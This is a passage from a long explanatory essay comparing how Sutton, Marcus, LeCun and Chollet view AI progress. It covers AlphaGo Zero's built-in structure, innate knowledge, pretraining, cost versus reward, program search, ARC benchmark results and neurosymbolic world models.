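In the 2025 post that welcomed Sutton's criticism of language models, Marcus called *The Bitter Lesson* "a truly great essay" but also "overstated, and fatally flawed". He summarised it as the claim that progress has always come from scaling and never from hand engineering. Sutton's actual claim is weaker, since he says that built-in knowledge always helps at first. Marcus had made a better objection in his 2018 paper, before the essay appeared. He argued that systems cited as triumphs of pure learning contain a lot of built-in structure, with AlphaGo Zero as his main example.

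### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe, used no human games. It began with random moves and repeated this loop:

1. A neural network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate $v$ of who will win.
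2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations with the network's help and arrives at better move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
3. The program picks its moves from the search and plays to the end. The result $z$ is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training moves $\mathbf{p}$ towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $v$ towards $z$.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, the quantity that training reduces is

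$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p}.$$

A better network makes the search stronger, and a stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from.

After three days and 4.9 million games of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". But the two programs also had different networks. When the researchers trained both designs on the same games, the new one was stronger by about 1,200 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. People had designed the better network, so we can't tell from the 100–0 score how much the program gained by ignoring human games.

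Two other comparisons are fairer. In one, the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves, and it was right about 60% of the time. This player was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training, despite being worse at predicting expert moves. Human knowledge gave an early advantage that didn't last, as Sutton's second and third observations predict.

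The other comparison involved AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games. Master had the same kind of network, search and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and used some hand-crafted features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days and 29 million games, beat it 89 games to 11. The match can't separate the effect of the human games from that of the features. But it shows that a program could become the strongest player in the world without either, which makes it the best evidence for Sutton's view.

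### What the programmers supplied

Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind say that AlphaGo Zero learned from a blank slate. Marcus replies that its programmers supplied the rules, the tree search and a network whose layout matched the board. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the rules of Go. Silver and his colleagues themselves list all of this except the search as domain knowledge. Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari games, which had neither rules nor a tree search. He suspects that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and concludes that AlphaGo Zero owed its strength partly to the extra structure.

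He also thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well if it took more knowledge out, and on this he was partly wrong. AlphaZero had already dropped the symmetries, even for Go, and still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, though it trained on batches twice as large. In 2019 DeepMind's MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, even though its own search used a learned model instead of the rules. All these programs kept the tree search, however, and AlphaGo Zero was far weaker without it, with an Elo rating of 3,055 instead of 5,185.

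Sutton and Marcus can both cite the Go program's use of search to support their views. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with computation, while Marcus regards tree search as a classical symbolic technique that people built in. They agree on how the program works, so this part of their dispute is mostly about words. They disagree in substance about whether designers should supply concepts such as objects and agents, but a Go program needs neither, so its success can't settle that question.

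### A perfect simulator

AlphaGo Zero's search needs exact rules to work out which position follows from each sequence of moves. The rules also let it practise quickly in simulation. A robot playing its 4.9 million training games on a physical board, at an hour each, would need about 560 years. Nobody has an exact simulator of a hospital or a family kitchen, and some mistakes there do permanent harm. MuZero could search without being given the rules because it learned to predict the game, but it still practised on a fast and exact simulator.

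Go also has no hidden information and no chance. Marcus points out that other games need different abilities, such as deciding under uncertainty in Civilization or forming coalitions in Diplomacy. Even within board games, the researchers trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi and Go. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reported that researchers were struggling to apply such systems outside games. Reinforcement learning has since succeeded in mathematics and programming, but mostly in systems that started from a language model.

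### The debate of 2017

LeCun and Marcus debated innateness at New York University on 5 October 2017. The university's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness organised the debate, and its announcement, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, compares their disagreement to an old one in cognitive science. Nativists think the brain relies on a lot of innate machinery for particular subjects, while empiricists think it relies mainly on general ways of learning.

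Marcus brought a list of ten things he thought AI systems should have from the start. Three were the requirements from *The Algebraic Mind*. Others, such as representations of objects, places and paths, came from the work of the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. The list also included causality, continuity in space and time, what objects can be used for, and the weighing of costs and benefits. By Marcus's account, the moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list, and LeCun answered that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus later decided his list was too short because he had left out time.

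Marcus's evidence comes mostly from animals and infants. Besides his own study of seven-month-olds, he cites findings that newborns can tell speech from similar artificial sounds and that newly hatched chicks seem to recognise faces. He also explains that evolution might build in an ability that an animal could learn if learning it would be too dangerous, as it would be for a baby ibex learning to walk on a cliff by trial and error.

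This is good evidence about animals, but machines, unlike the ibex, can copy what others have learned. Sutton told Patel that every child has to learn about the world again, whereas one digital agent could learn about it once and its knowledge could then be copied to others. A new robot could therefore leave the factory able to walk even if no engineer had worked out how walking is done. Marcus admits that the positive half of his case is weaker. As far as he knew, nobody had systematically tested which kinds of innate knowledge would help across many problems, and he calls it an open question whether general AI needs such knowledge.

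### LeCun's drives and Chollet's core knowledge

Marcus found it ironic that LeCun took the empiricist side, because in 1989 LeCun had justified convolution by writing that networks generalise better when they have more built-in knowledge of the task. In the discussion that See summarises, LeCun answered that such structure is necessary but regrettable. It always rests on assumptions that are wrong for some of the data. He said that a network without it would work just as well but take longer to train, and guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. He has been partly right, since his own V-JEPA 2 uses a transformer instead.

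LeCun is much more willing to build in drives. At Stanford, he and Manning agreed that, ideally, a system's reward should be innate and understanding the world should be its own reward. In his 2022 design, engineers write a fixed set of costs, while the world model learns its content from data. Although he calls structure an evil, the design has a lot of it, with six modules. His collaborators have had to add more, such as the training term that made H-JEPA's encoder keep track of the robot arm. That term reflects what people knew about the task, though it is neither a fact nor a module.

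Chollet's position is intermediate. His 2019 paper borrows from Spelke the idea of core knowledge, a small set of notions that people have at birth or acquire very early. He names four groups:

- objects, which hold together, persist and affect one another by contact
- agents, which pursue goals
- numbers and counting, with simple arithmetic
- basic geometry, such as lines, symmetry and being inside something

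Spelke divides core knowledge differently. In an email that Marcus quotes, she lists six systems, including one for social relationships and two for geometry. She thinks there can't be many more, because an infant would have trouble choosing which one to use.

Chollet uses his list of basic notions mainly to make tests fair. A puzzle about chess or English grammar favours whoever has studied the subject, but one in which coloured cells fall to the floor requires only what a small child knows, so a person and a machine can start with roughly the same knowledge. He lets programmers write these notions in by hand or the machine learn them beforehand, as long as everyone knows which ones the test assumes.

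Sutton's list of what not to build in includes objects, agents and space. This doesn't quite contradict Chollet's list, because Chollet is describing what a test may assume, while Sutton is saying what an engineer should do. But they would judge AlphaGo Zero very differently. Sutton admires it for needing no human games. By Chollet's measure, it is a very strong player that needs too many games to learn. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaGo Zero needed 27 times as many in its shorter training run.

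### Is human text a good place to start?

Sutton thinks companies that train a model on text before applying reinforcement learning are repeating the old mistake of building in human knowledge. He told Patel that language models are an odd case for the bitter lesson, because they use massive computation but also rely on lots of human knowledge. He said that adding more of that knowledge makes them better, which "feels good". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would then be another instance of the lesson.

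Patel asked why those systems couldn't begin as language models. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad in principle, but said that in practice "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that researchers get psychologically locked into that approach.

These are two separate claims, and the history of Go supports only one of them. AlphaGo started from human games and became the first program to beat a world champion. About a year and a half later, the same laboratory published a stronger program that learned without human games. Starting from human games was eventually superseded, as Sutton predicts for language models, but it had been useful, and it didn't prevent the laboratory from changing methods. AlphaProof also began with human proofs before it learned from its own.

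The usual reply to Sutton is that text gives a system a useful prior. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a post that MarketNews reprinted that "Pretraining is our crappy evolution." Animals start with what evolution gave them. Engineers can't rerun evolution, but they can pretrain models on a huge number of documents, which can get billions of weights to a state where learning by trial and error is feasible. Karpathy calls this one candidate solution to the "cold start problem".

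If a task has one correct answer, ten tokens long, and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a network that picks tokens at random will find the answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so it will almost never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts can start improving immediately. In Go, every finished game has a winner, even when both sides play at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first games. This difference is a good reason to doubt that its success carries over to proofs and programs.

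In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek took a model pretrained on text and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. The model, R1-Zero, improved from about 16% to over 70% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for strong American school students. Later that year, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models trained this way with the original models. When allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem, the original models solved at least as many. In those cases, reinforcement learning had mainly made the models do reliably what they could already do occasionally. This confirms that the text supplied a useful prior. It also lends some support to Sutton's worry that such systems stay close to what people have taught them, though developers have since used far more reinforcement learning.

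Reinforcement learning without text has made progress too. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human demonstrations. Finding diamonds takes many steps, from cutting wood to making an iron pickaxe. DreamerV3 learned a world model from its own play and practised inside it, much as Sutton recommends. But its designers gave it a reward for each of twelve milestones, so people still specified which steps mattered. Minecraft is also a simulator, like Go, so failure has no real-world consequences.

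A direct test would be to train the same system with and without human text, on the same tasks and with the same total computation. No company seems to have published a large-scale test of this kind. Neither Oak Lab nor David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence seems to have released a system to compare with a language model at mathematics or programming.

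## Programs, learned representations or reward: where the remedies conflict

Whatever designers build into a system, they must also decide in what form it stores what it learns and what makes it prefer one action to another. The four skeptics give different answers. Some of their disagreements are mostly about vocabulary, and designers can avoid others by combining two remedies.

### LeCun and Sutton: cost and reward

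In his 2024 Harvard slides, LeCun advised researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of model-predictive control, in which a system simulates several sequences of actions and carries out the start of the best one. He would keep reinforcement learning for cases where an action doesn't have the predicted result, so that the system can use the error to correct its world model or its critic, the module that estimates future costs. In slides for an earlier colloquium, LeCun (2022) compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake. The cake is learning to predict hidden parts of the input, which gives a system far more to learn from than an occasional reward.

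Sutton puts reward first, but he has worked on planning for decades. His 1990 paper, the first entry in Stanford's *World Models and Model-Based RL Reading List*, describes an agent that learns a model from its own experience, uses it to imagine further steps, and trains its value function on those steps as if they were real. LeCun (2022) writes that the smooth, trainable world models he favours are making a comeback in reinforcement learning after long neglect.

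On paper the two men's planners are nearly the same. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that LeCun's cost module produces a single number for the agent's discomfort. If $C$ is the immediate cost and $K$ is the critic's estimate of all costs after the planning horizon $H$, the planner looks for the actions that minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} C(s_t) + K(s_H).$$

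An agent like Sutton's, planning over the same horizon, would maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t + V(s_H),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step and $V$ is the value function. Leaving discounting aside, if the reward is the cost with a minus sign and the value is the critic's estimate with a minus sign, both planners choose the same actions. The two men still disagree about where the objective comes from, and about whether a system should learn mainly by watching or by acting.

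*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (Wollowski, 2024), a summary of LeCun's position paper, quotes his wish for machines whose behaviour is "driven by intrinsic objectives" and not by external rewards. Engineers write a fixed cost function and a user adds a target for the task at hand, so the machine doesn't choose its own objectives. Because the system can calculate the cost of a state it has only imagined, it can reject a plan that would hurt somebody without ever having hurt anybody. Sutton's agent receives its reward from outside and has to learn which situations lead to it, so it can foresee a penalty only if its experience so far lets it predict one.

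This advantage is smaller than it looks because LeCun's fixed cost function has to work on a learned representation, a list of numbers without labels. Measuring the distance to a picture of the goal is easy. But to penalise coming too close to a person, engineers would have to train a detector on examples to recognise people from those numbers. The fixed rule would be only as reliable as that detector.

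V-JEPA 2 shows how heavily LeCun relies on learning from observation. It learned from about 16,000 times as many hours of ordinary video as of robot recordings, and even in those recordings people controlled the robot arms. According to the abstract, which Language Log reprints, it then planned without any task-specific reward. Sutton's agent would learn from the results of its own actions. On Sequoia's podcast, Javed gave the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Specialists would first have to work out what data could teach it to do this, whereas a drone that learned by flying around could collect its own data.

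But learning by acting is most attractive where mistakes do little harm, as in a video game. Learning by watching helps most where mistakes are expensive, as when a drone crashes. A system can also do one and then the other, though Sutton would still object that V-JEPA 2 had stopped learning by the time it was deployed.

### LeCun against Marcus and Chollet: gradients and exact programs

LeCun prefers continuous representations largely because computers can train them efficiently. After a wrong prediction, a single pass backwards through the network gives the direction in which to adjust every weight. A program offers no such direction, because replacing a step such as "move down" with "rotate" changes its output completely. Even a program one step away from the right one may do no better on the examples than a random one.

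Without a direction, the computer has to search, and the number of candidates grows very fast. With 20 basic operations, there are

$$20^8 = 25{,}600{,}000{,}000 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{10}$$

programs of eight steps. A computer that tested a million a second would need about seven hours to try them all. For programs of 12 steps it would need 130 years.

This search produces a rule that works exactly and can be reused. If the system has already found a useful four-step routine and stored it as a single operation, an eight-step program containing that routine shrinks to five steps. With 21 operations to choose from at each step, that leaves about 4 million candidates instead of 26 billion. A network can also reuse what it has learned, but nobody can extract one skill from its weights and transfer it to another network with the same guarantee that it will still work.

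Chollet hopes to make the search itself more like training. According to Summify's summary of an interview with him, Ndea is developing "symbolic descent", a method meant to replace gradient descent for models made of symbols. It aims for the most concise model that explains the data. The underlying idea, the minimum description length principle, is to choose the model $M$ that minimises

$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

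where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to write down the model and $L(D \mid M)$ is the number needed to write down whatever in the data $D$ the model fails to explain. A program that memorises every example has a long first term, and one that is too simple has a long second term. The summary doesn't explain how the descent would work, and the difficulty of finding a direction among discrete programs is exactly what such a method would have to overcome.

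A system can look for short descriptions without searching through programs, though. *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* presents CompressARC, a network that starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve. It uses gradient descent to search for a compact description of that puzzle, which includes the answer. CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. The score is low, but it shows that a continuous system can learn something from two or three examples without having seen any other puzzle.

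### Why Marcus doubts AMI Labs

Marcus expects LeCun's company to fail, partly for a technical reason. He argues that a world model has to consist of explicit, structured knowledge about time, space, causality, people, places, objects and events, which the system can retrieve directly. He thinks a system needs this to reason formally and avoid making things up. In his view, LeCun has built "just another opaque, uninterpretable neural network", and several years of work on JEPA at Meta produced only a handful of papers that don't seem groundbreaking. He also reprints a LinkedIn post that makes the stronger claim that JEPA contains no geometry, physics or causal map, and that it can't recover once its input stops resembling its training data.

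Marcus wrote this around the time LeCun left Meta, before the H-JEPA results. In the maze experiment, H-JEPA's upper levels tracked the robot's position without being explicitly trained to, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about geometry. But H-JEPA needed an extra training term to represent a robot arm, which supports the weaker claim that prediction alone doesn't ensure that a network represents what matters.

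His other reason is about management. Marcus accuses LeCun of systematically ignoring or belittling researchers who had his ideas first, names nearly a dozen of them, and predicts very low morale at the company if LeCun behaves the same way there. Marcus is on the list himself, so he is hardly a neutral judge. If the company failed because of LeCun's leadership, its failure would be little evidence against world models.

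### Marcus against Chollet: written or discovered rules

Marcus and Chollet both want explicit rules but expect them to come from different sources. Marcus admires some of the work of Doug Lenat, who from 1984 had people write common-sense knowledge into a database called Cyc. Marcus's *The Next Decade in AI* describes how Cyc could work out what the characters in *Romeo and Juliet* believe at different points in the plot. This requires a lot of background knowledge, such as the fact that someone who looks dead will probably be taken for dead, and no system could infer all of it from three examples.

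A database of hand-written knowledge helps little with a task that its writers didn't foresee. Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance, and a system has to build each one from simpler concepts as it solves the puzzle. Hand-written knowledge would also count for little under Chollet's measure. Marcus cares more about whether the answer is right than about whether the knowledge came from the system or from the people who built it.

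Background knowledge can rule out absurd programs that happen to fit three examples, and a system that finds its own programs can fill some of the gaps in that knowledge. If Chollet's growing library works, it will become a collection of explicit, inspectable knowledge, close to what Marcus wants, though the system will have written most of it. Chollet and Marcus would still disagree about how much the library must contain at the start. Chollet would begin with a few basic notions, which are enough for puzzles with coloured grids but probably not for understanding Shakespeare.

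### Chollet against Sutton: one new task or a whole life

Chollet rates a system as less intelligent the more experience it needs to learn a given skill, while Sutton wants an agent to have as much experience as possible. Whether these views really conflict depends on how long the agent is observed.

Imagine two systems that play one new game after another. System A needs 100 moves to master each game, however many it has played. System B is a slow starter that needs 1,000 moves for its first game, but what it learns carries over, so each game takes 10% fewer moves than the one before. After $n$ games, A has used $100n$ moves and B has used

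$$1{,}000 + 900 + 810 + \dots = 10{,}000\,(1 - 0.9^n).$$

B becomes the faster learner at its 23rd game, but its total number of moves doesn't fall below A's until the 100th. On a test of 55 games, A would look much better, with 5,500 moves against nearly 10,000. Over thousands of games, B would do much better, because its total never exceeds 10,000.

B would be hard to credit for this under Chollet's formula. By its 200th game, most of what B knows counts as priors, because it had that knowledge before the game began. Sutton doesn't object to such prior knowledge. He told Sequoia's hosts that a mind has prior knowledge and then gains more, which becomes prior knowledge too. To measure B fairly, Chollet would have to treat its whole life as one task and count only what it had at birth as priors. His definition allows for this, but the ARC tests don't measure learning over a whole life.

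The example assumes that learning transfers between games, which Sutton admits nobody is seeing yet. Without transfer, B would need 1,000 moves for every game, and A would always be better. But an efficient learner that forgot each game could never build on what it had learned. Chollet wants a library for this reason, so his remedy and Sutton's are more compatible than their ways of measuring learners.

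### An illustration: one game, four designs

The following game is an illustration. Nobody has run these four designs on it, and most of them exist only in part.

The screen shows a grid with a movable square, a yellow cell, a wall with a brown cell in its only gap, a green cell behind the wall, and a bar of 30 lights. There are four arrow keys and no instructions. The yellow cell is a key, the brown one is a door and the green one is the exit. Pressing an arrow key uses one unit of energy, even if the square doesn't move.

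Suppose all four systems begin with the same ten moves. They press left, right, up and down, which returns the square to its starting point. They press right again and bump into the brown cell. Then they go left five times, and on the last step the yellow cell disappears. Twenty lights are still on. The brown cell is six moves away and the green one is ten. The best eleventh move is right, but no system has seen the door open yet.

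| Design | What it learns from ten moves | How it chooses the eleventh | What it keeps for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Small corrections to a world model that it had already learned from recordings of other games | Simulates sequences of up to 20 moves and starts the one with the lowest cost | Its encoder, world model and critic, with the corrections |
| Marcus | An updated record: key held, door closed, energy 20 | Applies the rule that keys open doors, plans a ten-move route and checks that the energy will last | The rules, and the fact that yellow cells are keys here |
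| Chollet | Several short programs that reproduce all ten results and disagree about what the yellow cell does | Heads for the brown cell, where the programs predict different outcomes | The program that survives, cut into parts for its library |
| Sutton | Slightly better predictions of what each key does, but nothing about winning | Follows habits from earlier games, such as carrying a new object to an obstacle | All its weights, which go on changing |

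The first ten moves don't reveal that the green cell is the exit, so each agent needs a reason to go there. LeCun's planner could head right immediately if someone gave it a picture of the square on the green cell as a goal and its world model predicted that the door would open. If it minimized only the energy it used, it would do nothing whenever that was an option. Sutton's agent gets no reward until it finishes a level. If it started with the same value for every situation, temporal-difference learning would leave those values unchanged after ten moves. The extra reward he proposes for understanding the surroundings would give it a reason to explore.

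Marcus's system looks the cleverest here, because it needs no evidence from this game to conclude that the door will open. But its rule about keys applies only if it recognises a plain yellow cell as a key. Otherwise, it has to experiment like the others.

Suppose that on the next level yellow cells lock doors instead of opening them. Marcus's system would start with a false assumption and need a way to revise it. Chollet's could discard its program after a single contradiction but would then have to search for a new one. One unexpected outcome would change the weights of Sutton's agent only a little, unless the agent had learned to adapt quickly. LeCun's planner would detect that its prediction had failed and plan again, but unless its world model changed, it would keep predicting that yellow cells open doors.

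### Programs and networks on the same puzzles

Some of these rival methods have been tried on the ARC puzzles. The most purely symbolic entry is AlexNot, which contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it in 2026 to find out how far a system could get without deep learning, and they describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge suggest which operations to try. An evolutionary search then varies and recombines programs, favouring those that compress the puzzle best. It keeps a range of good programs, weighted by plausibility, instead of a single winner.

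AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger compare it with the 2025 contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the third-place team scored 12.64% and the winner, NVARC, scored 24.03%. NVARC cost about $0.20 per puzzle, more than 5,000 times as much as AlexNot.

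These scores come from different puzzles. According to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark has public, semi-private and private test sets of 120 puzzles each. The live Kaggle leaderboard uses the semi-private set, and the final ranking uses the private one. Programmers can study the public puzzles while they write their pattern-matchers. AlexNot's 13.33% represents only 16 of 120 puzzles solved, so its true success rate could easily be 8% or 20%.

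Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, and the combined system scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC is a neural system built by NVIDIA researchers, who moved much of the reasoning into synthetic puzzles prepared beforehand. The network trains further on the examples in each new puzzle. If the two systems' successes were unrelated, together they would solve about 34% of puzzles. If AlexNot solved only puzzles that NVARC could already do, adding it would not raise NVARC's score. The actual result is close to 34%, which suggests that the systems fail on different puzzles, but this is only a rough check because the scores come from different sets of puzzles.

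A small neural network did better than AlexNot and cost much less than a large language model. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (September 2026) described a transformer with 75 million parameters that solved about 76% of the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, with two guesses per puzzle. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or less than 40 seconds for each of the set's 400 puzzles. A faster version took 17 minutes in all and scored about 44%.

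The researchers originally wanted a network that would guide an evolutionary search towards the right grid, much as Chollet recommends. That didn't work as well as they had hoped, but the helper network that proposed candidate solutions turned out to be good at solving the puzzles itself.

The system has some prior knowledge built in. The network receives the row and column of every cell, so it doesn't have to discover that grids are two-dimensional. The researchers trained it on recoloured, rotated and enlarged puzzles, which taught it that such changes leave the rule intact. Simple symbolic checks also discard answers that break a pattern common to all the examples, such as a fixed ratio between the sizes of the grids. The training data included the example pairs, but not the answers, from the puzzles the network was later tested on. This is legitimate, since every solver may look at the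 examples, but it means the puzzles weren't entirely new to the network when it answered.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | | 13.33%, public set | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| NVARC | | 24.03%, private set | About $0.20 a puzzle |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | | 31.53%, Kaggle leaderboard | |
| Cognizant, one network | About 76%, public set | About 17% | Just over four hours on one H100 (for ARC-AGI-1) |
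| Cognizant, eight networks | About 80% | About 22% | |

Even smaller networks have done reasonably well. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2 for a network that refines its answer by repeatedly running the same few layers. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined an earlier network of this kind, with 7 million parameters, and found that its score depended heavily on voting among its answers to many transformed copies of each puzzle and on a separate learned code for each puzzle. The paper also reports that an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same small dataset, solved about 2%.

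*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends that anyone comparing ARC systems state how new the puzzles were and how much the solver adapted to them. Both criteria make these results hard to use as evidence for any one remedy. AlexNot has hand-written knowledge of grids, Cognizant's network has a grid-shaped input and uses many altered copies of its training puzzles, and neither can do anything else without new work. The small systems do show that knowledge of the task can replace a great deal of scale, which is the first half of Sutton's bitter lesson. Sutton would expect this advantage not to last, and it did not last on these two tests, since large language models using far more computation had passed 90% on both by mid-2026.

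### What hybrids settle

*Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) tests Marcus's technical objection to LeCun almost directly. It compares a neurosymbolic world model with LeWorldModel, the small JEPA. In one of its grid games, the player has to avoid lava, open a door by stepping on a button, and reach a goal in the next room.

Their hybrid uses a neural encoder to estimate, for each cell in the picture, how true it is that the cell contains the player, a wall, lava or another element. It then predicts the next state with written rules, for instance that a player who moves right ends up one cell to the right unless there is a wall. Training adjusts only the encoder. The labels don't give the positions of objects and describe only whole runs, such as whether the player ever reached the goal. The encoder therefore has to learn an interpretation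 of the pictures that is consistent with both the rules and the labels.

| Share of test levels solved | Hybrid | LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms with a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9% | 7.2% |
| Sliding puzzle, up to 20 moves | 100% | 69.1% |
| Sliding puzzle, no more moves than the shortest solution | 100% | 3.6% |

The comparison is uneven because the hybrid received the complete rules of each game, while LeWorldModel had to learn them. For the door that keeps opening and closing, the researchers gave the hybrid new rules, but LeWorldModel had not encountered one before. They helped LeWorldModel in other ways, by giving it a reward at every training step and letting it replan from the current screen after every five moves during play. The hybrid planned everything from the first picture.

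With a simple probe, the researchers could read the objects' positions from LeWorldModel's representation of a single picture about as accurately as from the hybrid's. The errors appeared when LeWorldModel predicted one step after another, and it almost never solved levels that needed more than 15 moves. So the continuous representation did contain the objects that Marcus cares about, but the learned rules for how they change weren't exact enough for long chains of reasoning.

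The experiment also shows how a hybrid can get gradients through logic. Andreoni and colleagues replace true and false with degrees between 0 and 1, and "and" can then be calculated by multiplying the degrees or by taking the smallest. If three conditions have degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, multiplying gives 0.144, and a change in any of the three changes the result. Taking the smallest gives 0.2, and small changes to the other two have no effect. The encoder learned well with multiplication and not at all with the smallest value. In planning, however, the smallest value with some random noise added solved 94.9% of the levels with the moving door, compared with 84.3% for multiplication. On this evidence, LeCun is right that learning needs smoothness, but a search through discrete actions may work better with something closer to strict logic.

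Someone still had to write the rules. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, let a language model do it. Their system, NeSyS, predicts what will happen next in text-based environments, including a simulated science laboratory and an online shop. A small language model gives each possible outcome a probability $p$. The researchers group its mistakes on a set of development questions, ask a larger model to write a short Python function that would correct each group, and keep a function only if it makes the system more accurate on the development questions, which are separate from the final test. The functions then adjust the probabilities:

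$$\tilde{p} = p \, e^{\gamma E}.$$

$E$ is the weighted sum of the functions' scores for that outcome, and $\gamma$ determines how much those scores count. Suppose the language model gives a probability of 0.6 that the shop will show a product page and 0.3 that it will show search results. One function, with a weight of 1, gives the product page a score of −1 because the user has only just typed a search. With the paper's default setting, $\gamma$ is about 1.69 here, which lowers the product page to 0.11, so the system picks the search results.

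| Correct predictions | Language model alone | Rules alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science laboratory, Llama with 1 billion parameters | 61.7% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| Science laboratory, Qwen with 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 58.4% | 71.0% |
| Online shop, Llama with 1 billion parameters | 45.9% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Online shop, Qwen with 4 billion parameters | 46.1% | 90.8% | 92.6% |

In the laboratory, where a prediction often depends on general knowledge, both the rules and the language model contributed. In the shop, which follows fixed procedures, the rules accounted for nearly all of the performance. The language models also needed less training, because the researchers could leave out many examples that the rules already covered. The combined system, trained on 45% of the laboratory data, did better than the same language model alone trained on all of it.

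NeSyS removes much of the conflict between Marcus and Chollet because a machine found its explicit rules and people can read them. It also lets a network handle what rules express badly. But the rules only make an outcome less probable and never forbid it, so Marcus still wouldn't get a guarantee. In *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Joffe and Eliasmith (2026) try to bring the two forms even closer together. Their ARC solver writes programs about objects and uses vector symbolic algebra, which encodes symbols as long lists of numbers that a computer can combine and take apart.

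Sutton would like little about either hybrid world model, because Zhao and colleagues freeze both the rules and the network before the final test, and Andreoni's hybrid can't discover a rule that nobody gave it. In principle, a hybrid could keep revising its rules as it worked, much as the Schema harness corrects its program within a game. Combining rules and networks also leaves open who supplies the objective. In the game with the button and the door, people wrote a formula stating that the player must eventually reach the goal, and the hybrid's planner looked for moves that made the formula true.

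## How each skeptic explains the progress of 2025 and 2026

Most of the progress of 2025 and 2026 came from hybrids that are less tidy than these research systems. Developers typically take a pretrained language model, train it further by reinforcement learning and put it in a harness that lets it write code, run it and read the results.

Suppose a user tells such a system that an online shop charges tax twice. The model reads the shop's code and writes a test that will fail until the bug is fixed. It changes one function, the harness runs the test, and the test still fails. The error message points to a second function, the model changes that one instead, and the test passes.

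Marcus can point to the test and the repaired program, which are explicit symbols that a computer handles exactly. Chollet can say that the system tried candidate programs until one fitted the example. Sutton can say that the model is good at this because it was rewarded for earlier successes. LeCun can answer that the system never had to predict what an action would do, because the shop is all text and every mistake could be undone.

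All four descriptions are accurate. They also go further than what the four men have said about such systems.

| | What he has said | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions | Programming agents succeed because they can try an action and undo it |
| Marcus | Claude Code is neurosymbolic, and that is why it is better | Without symbolic tools, language models would have improved little |
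| Chollet | OpenAI's o3 seemed to search for a program, written as a chain of reasoning | An agent that edits code until a test passes is doing program synthesis |
| Sutton | A system can have the goal of finding a proof, and agents that run their code are an early sign of learning from experience | Reward, more than text, explains the recent progress |

### What counts as a pure language model

Chollet made the remark about o3 in December 2024, and he was guessing, because OpenAI had not published how the model worked. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, described its predecessor, o1, as just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and said o3 took the same training further. Both descriptions may be right, because a network that generates one token at a time can still try an approach, drop it and try another, which is a kind of search. But the choice of description affects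 whether o3's success on Chollet's first test counts as a success for language models or for program search, the method he recommended.

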